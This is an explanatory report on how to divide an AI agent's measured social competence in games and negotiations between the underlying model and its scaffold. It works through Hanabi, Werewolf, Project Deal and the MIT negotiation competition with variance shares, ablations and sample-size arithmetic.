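# How much of an AI agent's measured social skill comes from the model and how much from its scaffold

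## The parts of a social agent and the tests it takes

A large language model takes in text and produces text. To make one play a card game, haggle over a price or argue with a voter, somebody has to write software that gives the model instructions, stores what has happened so far and turns the model's answers into moves. The model and this software together make up an agent. Since about 2023, researchers have tested such agents on tasks whose outcome depends on understanding and affecting other agents or people. Social competence means success at these tasks. Researchers usually publish the results under the name of the model alone, although the software contributed to every move.

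DeepSeek R1, a model released in January 2025, shows how much this can matter. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, a collection of planning and social games for language models, had two copies of R1 play Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, and the pair averaged 6.0. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, also had two copies of R1 play Hanabi, with a simple prompt, and the pair scored 14.2. Experienced human players score about 18 to 23. R1 is an old model by now and neither score is a guide to current ones, but the gap raises a question that applies to any model, which is how much can be concluded about the model from a score like these.

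Yao and colleagues attributed R1's low and erratic scores to the model itself, reading them as a sign of "insufficient strategic reasoning capabilities". Ramesh and colleagues blame unstable evaluation protocols instead. There is little evidence for the most obvious explanation, a difference in the prompt (the text that each group's software sent to the model). Ramesh and colleagues compared their simple prompt with the SPIN-Bench one, but they used a different model, Grok-3-mini, in ten runs of a single five-player deal. The SPIN-Bench prompt did better, 14.5 against 12.2. If it also helps R1, it cannot be the reason R1 scored so low.

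Chance looks at least as likely. Ramesh and colleagues averaged over ten games with fixed shuffles of the deck, and they complain that the SPIN-Bench paper doesn't report its number of games. For the eight other models in that benchmark, all 32 Hanabi averages are multiples of 0.2, which is what five games per setting would produce. R1's averages (6.0, 16.0, 11.3 and 13.0 with two, three, four and five players) don't all fit this pattern, but they would fit three games each. With so few games, one very low score can change the average a lot. In the Grok-3-mini runs, a single early defeat with 3 points on the table lowered a ten-run average from 13.2 to 12.2. It would have lowered a three-game average by more than three points. We can't determine the cause without runs of R1 under both set-ups on the same deals.

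### Model and scaffold

DeepSeek made R1 in two broad stages, pretraining and post-training. Pretraining, the first training on text, produced DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the pretraining data consisted of web pages and e-books. A model that has had only this first training is called a pretrained model. Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model behaves.

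DeepSeek post-trained V3-Base in two different ways, producing the chat model DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1, which is trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. *DeepSeek* (2025), an overview of the company's models, describes V3's post-training as fine-tuning on example answers followed by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs). R1's post-training started with more than 100,000 filtered samples of worked reasoning, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Next came large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, fine-tuning on about 800,000 further samples (about a quarter of them general queries), and a final mixed round of reinforcement learning. Since V3 and R1 share a pretrained model, any real difference between them under identical conditions comes from post-training.

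The underlying model is the language model as its provider serves it, with all its training and built-in reasoning, before anything is added around it. In the Hanabi games, the underlying model is R1, not V3-Base. The common phrase "base model" is ambiguous. *DeepSeek-R1* uses it for the pretrained network, while Ramesh and colleagues use the label "Base" for a small Qwen model that had already been post-trained.

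The scaffold is everything in the agent other than the model: prompts, memory, planning code, tools and the loop that runs them. Many engineers call it the "harness". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms and notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, answer format) and "harness" for the code that calls the model and determines when to stop, though it acknowledges that usage varies. The broad sense is better for dividing a score between model and scaffold, because both layers come from outside the model.

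*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as an LLM plus a harness. This describes how the agent is assembled and doesn't imply that the model's and scaffold's contributions to a score can be added together. The division between model and scaffold can also fall within a single ability. When R1 reasons at length about a position, that reasoning belongs to the model because DeepSeek trained it to do so, but when a prompt tells a chat model to think step by step, the instruction belongs to the scaffold.

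### One turn through the loop

In Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, running from 1 up to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared information tokens to point out every card of one colour or one number in another player's hand. Discarding a card returns one token. If a played card fits no stack, the players lose one of their three lives, and losing the third ends the game. Otherwise, play stops when all the stacks are complete, or one round after the deck runs out. The score is the sum of the highest cards on the five stacks.

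Ramesh and colleagues print a complete turn by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at the very end of a two-player game. The prompt opens with a standing instruction that ranks safe plays ahead of useful clues and clues ahead of discards, so even a "simple" prompt includes some strategy. The scaffold then converts the position from the game engine's data into words: three lives, one token, an empty deck, the stacks at red 2, yellow 4, green 2, white 3 and blue 1, the discards, the partner's hand, and what the hints so far have told each player. The hints had identified one of o4-mini's own cards as the blue 2. The prompt ends with a numbered list of 17 legal moves.

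The scaffold supplies memory at the same step. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the new text must include anything it should know about earlier turns. Here the only information about earlier turns was the record of hints. The same researchers also tried a scaffold that adds deductions from the game engine and another in which the model keeps its own notes.

The model then reasoned that this was the last turn, that only a successful play could raise the score from 12, and that the blue 2 could be played. It rated each legal move between −1 and 1 and named move 8. Code then has to find that number in the answer, match it to a legal move and pass the move to the engine, which adds the card and raises the score to 13. Earlier in a game, the loop would then repeat for the partner.

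Much can go wrong in that last step. Ramesh and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini models sometimes answered in the wrong format, which made whole runs fail, and they recommend code that calls the model again until it gives a valid answer. SPIN-Bench allows ten retries after illegal moves and then counts the game as lost. Its Hanabi prompt asks for the chosen action as a whole number, but the sample answer that Yao and colleagues print has the number in quotation marks, which makes it text. A strict parser would reject that answer and a lenient one would accept it, even though the model chose the same card. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds that a provider's content filter can block a request before the model runs, and a benchmark that looks only at answers may then record a failure at the task.

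### The tests

These tests of social competence mostly measure two abilities, social reading and social influence. Social reading is using what others say and do to infer what they know, want or hide. Social influence is changing what others believe or decide through communication. Hanabi depends heavily on social reading, because a player has to work out why a partner chose a particular clue and give clues that the partner will understand. But the players share a goal and every clue must be true, so no player needs to persuade another.

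In the game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and know one another, and the rest are villagers. Each night the werewolves kill a villager, and each day the survivors argue and vote one player out. Some villagers have special powers, such as the seer, who learns one player's true side every night. The village wins by removing all the werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal the villagers in number. Villagers mostly need social reading, while werewolves need social influence to talk the others into a wrong vote, so a win rate averaged over both roles mixes the two skills.

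Avalon also hides an informed minority in a larger group, but no players are eliminated. Players take turns proposing a team for each of up to five quests. Everyone votes on the team, and its members then secretly choose success or failure, with one failure usually enough to fail the quest. The good side needs three successes, but even then the evil side wins if it can identify Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil. Merlin must therefore influence the votes without appearing to know anything, which requires paying close attention to what others infer from each remark.

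Diplomacy puts seven powers on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win. Before each round of moves, the players exchange public and private messages, but promises aren't binding. They then write secret orders, which take effect simultaneously. An attack on a defended space usually needs support from a second unit, often an ally's. The game calls for both social abilities and a lot of planning. Yao and colleagues ran it with and without messages. In a game among four agents, OpenAI's o1 finished with 17 supply centres without messages and 10 with them, while GPT-4o went from 15 to 17. They appear to have played one game of each kind, which is too few to establish that negotiation hurt o1, but the games without messages show that an agent can win many supply centres without negotiating.

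Tracking how other players respond to individual messages comes closer to measuring influence. In the same study, other players accepted 67% of o1's proposals and 37% of GPT-4o's, based on a language model's labels of the chat logs. This measure is still imperfect, because peace offers are presumably easier to accept, and o1 sent about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one, compared with about three for GPT-4o.

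In price bargaining, the seller has a private floor *c* and the buyer has a private ceiling *v*. A deal at price *p* leaves the seller with a gain of *p* − *c* and the buyer with *v* − *p*, so the two gains always sum to *v* − *c*. If *v* is below *c*, no price suits both sides. With a floor of 40 and a ceiling of 60, a price of 55 gives the seller 15 of the 20 available. An agent needs social reading to guess the other side's limit and influence to shift their offer, but the final price doesn't measure these skills separately.

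Persuasion experiments replace the other agents with human participants. Typically, people say how far they agree with a claim, read a message from the model or chat with it, and then answer again. A control group goes through the same steps without the persuasion. The effect is the average change in the first group minus that in the control group. Of the six tests, this one measures social influence most directly. Understanding a participant may help the model find the right argument, but it isn't scored separately.

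### What a score belongs to

Each score in these tests reflects the combination of model, scaffold, other players and rules. Both Hanabi studies filled every seat with copies of one model, so R1's scores of 6.0 and 14.2 are for games in which its partner was also R1. Cross-play, in which the partners run on a different model or scaffold, could give a different score. The rules, including the number of players, also affect the result. In SPIN-Bench, R1 scored 6.0 with two players and 16.0 with three under the same style of prompt, though the small number of games probably accounts for part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues conclude that what a score can show depends on what the evaluators held fixed, particularly whether they set out to compare models inside one shared scaffold or to compare complete agents.

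R1's scores give anyone choosing between models a reason to be cautious about rankings. Its 6.0 puts it just below GPT-4o, a chat model without built-in reasoning that scored 6.6 in the same two-player test, and far below o1 at 16.4. A score of 14.2 would put it second of the nine. But the higher score can't fairly replace the lower one in the table, because the other eight models played with the SPIN-Bench scaffold and their scores might also change with a different one.

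*The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes teams of developers who see a benchmark score move by a few points and don't know why. The paper is about coding agents, but people building negotiating agents face the same problem. Every memory module or planner costs money to run, and a part that helped last year's model may not help its successor. To find out, the builder needs an ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one part and measures the change in score.

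The split between model and scaffold matters most to people who judge how dangerous an AI system is. A developer or regulator may set a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards, for a skill such as manipulation, and Ramesh and colleagues note that skill at modelling other people's beliefs could be used for social engineering. A low score from a poor scaffold therefore gives little reassurance, especially for a model such as R1, whose weights anyone can download and run with a better scaffold after the test. This is why evaluators work on elicitation, which means using prompting, scaffolding or training to bring out a model's full ability. If most of a high score comes from a planner that the evaluators built, the complete agent may well be dangerous, but safeguards on the model alone could miss the part that makes it so.

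## How to divide a score between model and scaffold

A model and its scaffold produce every score together, but an evaluator can change one of them and measure how much the score moves. How to interpret that movement depends on what the evaluator wants to know, such as how models rank inside the same scaffold or how well each model does inside the best scaffold anyone has found for it.

### Comparing models and comparing whole agents

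Zhu and colleagues give the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on one benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold, the four-point difference is evidence about the models, at least in that scaffold. If a separate team tuned a scaffold for each model, the difference is between two complete agents, and the lower-scoring agent may contain the better model.

A company that wants to put a new model into its existing negotiation software needs a comparison of models in the same scaffold. A company buying a finished negotiating agent needs a comparison of complete agents, each with its own scaffold. Someone judging how dangerous a model could become usually needs the model's score with the best scaffold found for it.

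A good fit between model and scaffold is part of what a buyer of a complete agent pays for, but in a ranking of models it is a source of error, since the next user may have another scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much this matters on benchmarks for coding, web browsing, customer service and similar work. Its reliability measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the differences in score contain no error. Rankings of complete agents reached 0.935 to 0.994, but rankings of underlying models reached only 0.148 to 0.841, depending on the benchmark. Unlimited extra tasks of the same kind would raise the figures for models by at most 0.097, because more tasks can't make up for having few scaffolds. Six of the nine benchmarks in the main dataset used only two scaffolds, and the other three used three.

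### A factorial experiment in Werewolf

An ablation on one agent measures what a part adds to that agent. To find out whether the part does the same for other models, an evaluator needs a factorial design, which tests every chosen model with every chosen scaffold.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, ran a small one. Most of their paper is about training models to play hidden-role games, but in this experiment they changed only the prompts. Five small models (the number before the "B" gives the size in billions of parameters) controlled the good side in Werewolf. A social-reading prompt required the agents to keep explicit beliefs about who held which role. A social-influence prompt required them to state what effect they wanted to have on the other players. Each model played with neither prompt, with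 one of them, and with both, against the same opponents and with the same rules, mix of roles and sampling settings. These are the percentages of games that the good side won, with averages added:

| Model | Neither prompt | Reading prompt | Influence prompt | Both prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 | 32 | 33 | 37 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15 | 16 | 17 | 23 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21 | 30 | 12 | 34 | 24.3 |
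| GLM-4-9B | 19 | 21 | 21.5 | 22 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14 | 18 | 16 | 19 | 16.8 |
| Average | 18.6 | 23.4 | 19.9 | 27.0 | 22.2 |

Agents given neither prompt still ran inside the standard game software, which is part of the scaffold. The experiment can only measure the effect of the two extra prompts, so a "scaffold share" calculated from it leaves out whatever the rest of the scaffold contributes.

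Every model won most often with both prompts, so the final column shows how each model does with the best of the four scaffolds tested. When all models share a scaffold, their ranking depends on which one it is. Qwen3-4B ranks second of five with neither prompt, last with only the influence prompt, and second again with both.

The reading prompt raised Qwen3-4B's win rate by nine points and Qwen2.5-14B's by one. When a scaffold's effect differs between models like this, it is called an interaction. If each prompt had changed all five models' win rates by the same number of points, there would be no interaction, and testing the prompts on one model would be enough to know their effect on the others.

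### The formula

A standard way to separate these influences is to write each score as a sum:

*Y* = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + noise

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) uses this formula for medical agents, and it works the same way for Werewolf. The overall mean of the 20 win rates is 22.2. A model's effect is its average win rate minus the overall mean, or +9.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and −5.5 for DeepSeek-7B. A scaffold's effect is its column average minus the overall mean, or −3.6 for neither prompt, +1.2 for the reading prompt, −2.3 for the influence prompt and +4.8 for both.

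The interaction is what a particular pairing adds or loses beyond the overall mean, the model effect and the scaffold effect. For Qwen3-4B with the influence prompt, those three terms add up to 22.2 + 2.0 − 2.3 = 21.9. The actual win rate was 12, a difference of −9.9. Some of that difference may be noise, meaning luck that would change if the same agent played new games. One win rate per pairing isn't enough to separate the interaction from noise. Wang and colleagues could separate them because they ran each of their 25 pairings three times, and the spread among repeats of one pairing measures the noise.

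Variance shares show how much of the spread in the table comes from each term. Each term's share is the sum of its squared effects over all 20 cells, divided by the total for all terms. Squaring stops positive and negative effects from cancelling out. The five squared model effects sum to 141.95, and each applies to four cells, which gives 567.8. The four squared scaffold effects sum to 42.7, and each applies to five cells, which gives 213.6. The squared leftovers sum to 222.8. The total is 1,004.2, so the model accounts for about 57% of the variance, the scaffold for 21%, and interaction plus noise for 22%. Zhang and colleagues don't report variance shares, so all the shares given here for their experiment were calculated for this report from their win rates.

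The shares of variance only describe why the 20 scores differ from one another, so they can't be used to divide a single score between model and scaffold. For example, Qwen2.5-7B won 37% of its games with each prompt, and it makes no sense to credit 57% of those wins to the model.

### Why the shares change with the selection

Leaving out a single model changes the picture:

| Models included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction plus noise |
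|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Without Qwen2.5-7B | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| Without Qwen3-4B | 79% | 15% | 6% |

Qwen2.5-7B scores far higher on average than the other models, so removing it eliminates most of the differences between models. The prompts have no larger effect on the remaining four, but the scaffold's share of the variation rises from 21% to 34% because the total is smaller. Qwen3-4B accounts for most of the variation that model and scaffold don't explain separately. Without it, the prompts seem to affect the other models in much the same way.

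The shares depend on what was tested. All five models here are small, and adding a much stronger one would probably raise the model's share. Replacing the two prompts with an elaborate planner might raise the scaffold's share. "The model explains 57%" is therefore incomplete without a list of the models, scaffolds and tasks used.

Larger studies have the same problem. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models play 50 computer-generated betting games in over 40,000 matches. It varied the model and the game, not the scaffold. The interaction between model and game was 0.62 times as large as the model effect before a correction for noise and 0.34 times as large after it, so about half of the apparent interaction was noise. Without one very weak model, Llama-3.3-70B, the corrected ratio was 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 1.31.

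A small average scaffold effect can hide large effects on individual models that cancel out. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) provides a social example, though it varies the size of the payoffs rather than the scaffold. It covers six models, five languages and ten payoff scales. The model explained 44.8% of the variance in cooperation and the payoff scale only 4.3%, but the interaction between them explained 19.1%. The payoff scale therefore mattered a good deal for particular models, despite its small average effect.

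The shares also depend on the unit of measurement. A rise from 2% to 7% multiplies the odds of winning by more than a rise from 42% to 47% does, so Hardy and colleagues work with the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, the Werewolf shares become 53%, 22% and 25%, so the choice matters little here. It would matter more if some win rates were close to 0 or 100%. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for making the statistical model behind a benchmark result explicit in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST.

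### When one part depends on another

The parts of a scaffold can also interact, even when the model stays the same. Qwen3-4B's win rate was 21% with neither prompt, 30% with the reading prompt alone, 12% with the influence prompt alone, and 34% with both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that persuasion helps only when the agent has a sound idea of whom to accuse, and that otherwise it strengthens mistaken suspicions.

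If these numbers are right, testing parts one at a time gives contradictory answers about what each is worth. Someone who starts with neither prompt and adds one would value reading at +9 points and influence at −9. Those values sum to zero, but the two prompts together add 13 points. Someone who starts with both prompts and removes one would value reading at 22 points and influence at 4, which sum to 26, twice the real gain. A developer who had tried the influence prompt only on the bare agent would have discarded it and missed the best combination.

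Shapley values are a common way to give each part a single number. They average what a part adds over every order in which a developer could have added the parts. For Qwen3-4B, the reading prompt adds 9 if it comes first and 22 if it comes second, an average of 15.5. The influence prompt adds −9 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, an average of −2.5. The two averages sum to 13, the true gain from both prompts. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) uses this method to divide credit among planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. But the averages are a poor guide to which parts to keep, because the best agent includes the influence prompt despite its negative value.

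Each added part doubles the number of combinations. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five parts (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection) on question answering and school mathematics. These aren't social tasks, but the arithmetic is the same. The small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.284 on the questions with tool use alone. Adding structured reasoning lowered that to 0.217, and adding reflection instead lowered it to 0.212. Adding both lowered it only to 0.271, so the separate effects didn't predict the combined effect. Over ten repeats, the contrast was smaller but in the same direction: 0.233 for tool use alone, 0.215 and 0.193 with one addition, and 0.220 with both.

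Liu also concludes that developers can't rely on building a scaffold step by step, keeping whichever part helps most each time. Liu's main example is the mathematics test, where such a search is said to stop at tool use alone, with 22% correct. Liu's own results contradict this, because adding reflection to tool use gave 33%, and then adding structured reasoning gave 43%, the best of all 32 combinations. A step-by-step search would also have worked for Qwen3-4B, by way of the reading prompt. The evidence against judging each part once, in a single setting, is stronger than the evidence against building step by step.

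### How many games it takes

Zhang and colleagues don't state how many games they used for each win rate in the prompt experiment. Nineteen of the 20 win rates are whole percentages, as they would be with 100 games each. The exception, GLM-4-9B's 21.5%, can't come from 100 games but could come from 200. The win rates are unlikely to all come from 200 games, because about half of them would then end in .5.

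The standard error of a win rate is its typical distance from the rate the same agent would reach over endless games. For a win rate *p* over *n* independent games, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 22%, that is 4.1 percentage points with 100 games and 2.9 with 200. The difference between two such cells has a standard error of 5.9 points with 100 games each, so a gap must be nearly 12 points to pass the usual 5% test. GLM-4-9B's three-point gain from both prompts is well below that.

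Qwen3-4B's surprising result is also less certain than it looks. Adding the influence prompt changed the score by +4 points when the reading prompt was present and by −9 when it was not, a difference of 13 points. With 100 games per cell, the standard error of that difference is 8.4, too large for the result to pass the usual significance test. With 200 games per cell, the standard error would be 5.9, and a 13-point difference would just pass. Luck is also likely to have contributed to the result, because it is the most striking among five models.

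Noise also affects the variance shares. With 100 games per cell and no interaction, the squared leftovers would still average about 201, compared with the actual 223. Subtracting the expected noise from all three terms gives 73% for the model, 24% for the scaffold and 3% for the interaction. With 200 games per cell, the same correction would give 63%, 22% and 14%. Readers therefore need the number of games per cell to tell whether the prompts really worked differently for different models.

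The average benefit of the prompts is much more certain because it is averaged over all five models. Both prompts together added 8.4 points on average (standard error 2.6, with 100 games per cell), and every model improved.

Many studies of game-playing agents use far fewer games than this. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested memory and strategy guides in Slay the Spire 2, a single-player card game. Its plainest agent won 3 of 10 games, and an agent with a library of strategy guides won 6 of 10. The researchers point out that if the two agents were equally good, a gap at least this wide would still turn up about 37% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.37). The 95% interval for the win rate runs from 11% to 60% for the first agent and from 31% to 83% for the second. Pooling all the agents with guides (18 wins in 30) and all those without (7 in 20) still gives *p* ≈ 0.15.

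The two agents also differed in their basic prompt. The comparison that changes only the guides is 4 wins against 6 (*p* ≈ 0.66). If the true win rates were 30% and 60%, a study would need about 40 games per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Around a win rate of 22%, the same chance of detecting a 10-point gain takes about 270 games per cell, and a 5-point gain takes nearly 1,100, because halving the effect quadruples the number of games needed.

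Tests with a fixed list of tasks are just as exposed to random variation between runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on 15 tasks with a simulated user. Changing only the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.667 to 0.400, a difference of four tasks. But when the researchers repeated one of Claude Sonnet's runs with nothing changed, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. Researchers can address this by repeating the whole test, but they need more repeats than most studies make. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents and found that the weaker of two agents scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws of three runs each. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that it takes about nine full runs per agent to detect a gain of two percentage points, and 36 to detect a gain of one.

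Picking the best scaffold adds a further error. If four scaffolds are equally good for a model and each is tested on 100 games, the highest win rate will be about four points too high on average. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of games and reporting its score on another.

### What to hold fixed

If something else changes along with the part being tested, the result will be wrong even with a large sample. At least five things should stay the same in an ablation or a comparison of models in one scaffold.

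- The model version, unless the model is what the evaluator is comparing. A provider can change a model without changing its name, and the reasoning setting matters as well, so Hardy and colleagues count GPT-5 at high and at minimal effort as two different models. Zhu and colleagues add that identical weights can give different answers when different software runs them.
- The token budget, meaning how much text the agent may read and write. A planner that calls the model five times per turn gives it more room to think, and the gain may come from that alone. Wang and colleagues count the extra calls that a scaffold makes to summarize its history against the same budget as everything else.
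- The opponents and partners, including their scaffolds. In Werewolf, a weaker set of werewolves would raise the villagers' win rate without any change in the villagers.
- The random seeds, which determine the deal of the cards or the roles. Shadarevian and colleagues played each deal twice with the seats swapped, so that neither model profited from a better hand. When two agents face the same deals, much of the luck cancels out of the difference between them, and the evaluator needs fewer games.
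- The rules for retries and failed answers. Repeated illegal moves lose the game in SPIN-Bench, while Shadarevian and colleagues replaced an unreadable answer with a random legal move (at most 0.33% of any model's moves). Cheng and colleagues replayed games that crashed. Each rule is defensible, but a scaffold tested under one of them isn't comparable with a scaffold tested under another.

A comparison of whole agents needs fewer controls, because retries, memory and how an agent uses its tokens are part of what is being compared. Wang and colleagues left these as each scaffold's developers had set them. The evaluator still has to fix the tasks, the opponents and the total budget. When some combinations of model and scaffold haven't been tested, a statistical model can sometimes estimate the missing results. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) did this for a coding benchmark. Its estimates of model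 ability correlated at 0.974 with those from a single shared scaffold, though both sets of estimates used results from that scaffold.

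## Instructions: roles, strategy advice and the wording of the situation

Instructions are the easiest part of a scaffold to change. Most of them are in the system prompt, a block of text that the scaffold sends before the conversation on every call to the model. Developers train models to follow these instructions throughout the conversation. Changing the system prompt changes the model's input but not its parameters. A new prompt can lead the model to use an ability it already has or give it information it lacked.

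The system prompt of a social agent usually sets a role, describes the situation and gives tactics. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament in which agents negotiated over a used chair, among other things. Each agent's prompt first assigned it the role of buyer or seller, then described the situation, including each side's alternative to a deal. The buyer could get a similar chair from a shop for $120 and the seller could sell to a shop for $40, so any price in between left both better off. The prompt ended with tactics written by the person who had entered the agent. One entrant told the agent that it was really a therapist and that it should build rapport, ask about the other side's life and make an extreme first offer.

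### Project Deal: two models in one market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 where AI agents traded second-hand goods for 69 of the company's employees. Claude, Anthropic's model, first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers shaped the agent's system prompt. The scaffold then called on agents in random order in a Slack channel to list an item, make an offer or close a deal, and the employees couldn't step in.

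Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. In one of the all-Opus markets, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

Anthropic estimated the effect of the model and the effect of telling an agent to bargain aggressively:

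| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 (*p* = 0.001) | not reported |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (*p* = 0.057) | +5.2 points (*p* = 0.43) |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 (*p* = 0.030) | about +$1 (*p* = 0.275), allowing for asking price |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 (*p* = 0.015) | +$0.56 (*p* = 0.778) |

Anthropic estimated the model's effect on prices by comparing sales of the same item across the four markets. The effects are large for a market with a median price of $12 and a mean of $20. One seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and for $65 when Opus did. Anthropic warns that the estimates could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, because agents weren't paired at random. That would matter for a study of haggling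 alone, but finding a keen buyer is also part of a trading agent's job.

The owners barely noticed the difference, so user satisfaction would have been a poor way to detect the model's contribution. They rated deals by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06, where 4 is the middle of a seven-point scale). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other and ranked the results, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be chance.

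To measure the effect of instructions, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for about $6 more, but most of that difference disappeared once Anthropic accounted for their asking prices, which were about $26 higher on average. The company concludes that model quality "mattered much more" than instructions in this experiment, though it notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

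The evidence for that conclusion is stronger on models than on instructions. Anthropic assigned models at random in the mixed markets, so it could compare the same person's results under Opus and under Haiku. But people chose their own instructions, and someone who asks for hard bargaining may also own different things or care more about money. Each person's instructions also stayed the same in all four markets, so Anthropic couldn't compare the same person's results with and without them.

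Project Deal is good evidence that the model mattered, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that aggressive instructions didn't, because its estimates for instructions are imprecise. For buyers with aggressive instructions, the reported *p*-value implies a 95% interval from paying roughly $3 less per item to paying $4 more, which includes the $2.45 that Opus saved. For the chance of selling an item, the estimates for the model and the instructions are nearly the same size, and neither is significant at the 5% level.

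It is also debatable whether the asking price is separate from the instructions. Anthropic reasonably removed its effect to isolate the bargaining style. But the asking price came from the same interview as the style, and an agent that starts from a higher figure may well end up with a higher price. Alternatively, the aggressive sellers may have had more valuable things to sell. Anthropic could have separated the two explanations by giving agents different asking prices for the same item.

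Other negotiation studies disagree about how much the model matters. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in retail price negotiations than if the agents had been equally capable. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four models with human negotiators, found that stronger models did not negotiate better. The gap between Opus and Haiku is therefore not a general estimate of how much a stronger model helps.

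### The MIT competition: many prompts and one model

Vaccaro and colleagues, most of them at MIT, reversed the design of Project Deal by fixing the model and letting people compete to write the best instructions. An early version of their paper covers 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations, and a later version covers 278 entrants, 451 agents and 180,098 negotiations. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

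In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over the price of a table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated over a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract, and each met every other agent in both roles. The contracts covered several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on issues that mattered less to them. An agent that failed to reach a deal gained nothing on the table or chair and got 500 points on a contract.

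The prompts made a big difference. In the chair negotiation, agents' average gains ranged from $9.80 to $49.13, out of $80 available to the two sides together. Each agent negotiated 392 times, so luck would typically shift its average by less than $2. In the table negotiation, the share of negotiations in which an agent reached a deal ranged from 9% to 96%.

To find out what the better prompts had in common, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each one from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertively pursuing one's own interests). One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts, and those ratings agreed well with the model's. The table shows how an agent's average result changes, according to the paper's regressions, when one of these scores goes from 0 to 100 and the other stays the same:

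| Negotiation | Average result | Effect of warmth | Effect of dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +$12 | −$2 (not significant) |
| Chair | $28 | +$6 | +$6 |
| Employment contract | 1,634 points | +223 | +52 (not significant) |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +452 | −33 (not significant) |

In the rental negotiations, the warmest agents scored higher overall than the coldest because they reached more deals, and a deal was worth about 2,700 points to each side, compared with 500 for an impasse. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, the warmest agents scored about 179 points less than the coldest.

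An agent called "The Art of the Deal" had a prompt telling it to win by ruthless tactics, which could lose it a deal. In one negotiation it was selling the chair, and the buyer eventually offered $120, which would have given the seller the entire $80 they were bargaining over. The agent held out for $140, and the buyer went to the shop instead. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will keep negotiating however badly it is treated.

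These effects have the same weakness as the results on aggression in Project Deal, because entrants wrote their own prompts and a warm prompt may also be better in other ways. The paper's example of a prompt that is neither warm nor dominant is "Be the worst negotiator possible". That agent's results count against cold prompts, even though the instruction to negotiate badly was a bigger problem than its coldness. The regression tables imply that warmth and dominance together explain only about 10% to 27% of the variation in agents' average results, depending on the negotiation.

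MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) identifies the overall winner as an agent called NegoMate. Its prompt told the model to write notes before negotiating, covering its goals, how much each issue was worth, when to walk away, what the other side probably wanted, and which strategy suited all this, and to keep the notes hidden from the other side. NegoMate earned the most points of any agent on the contracts and left its counterparts more satisfied than nearly every other agent did.

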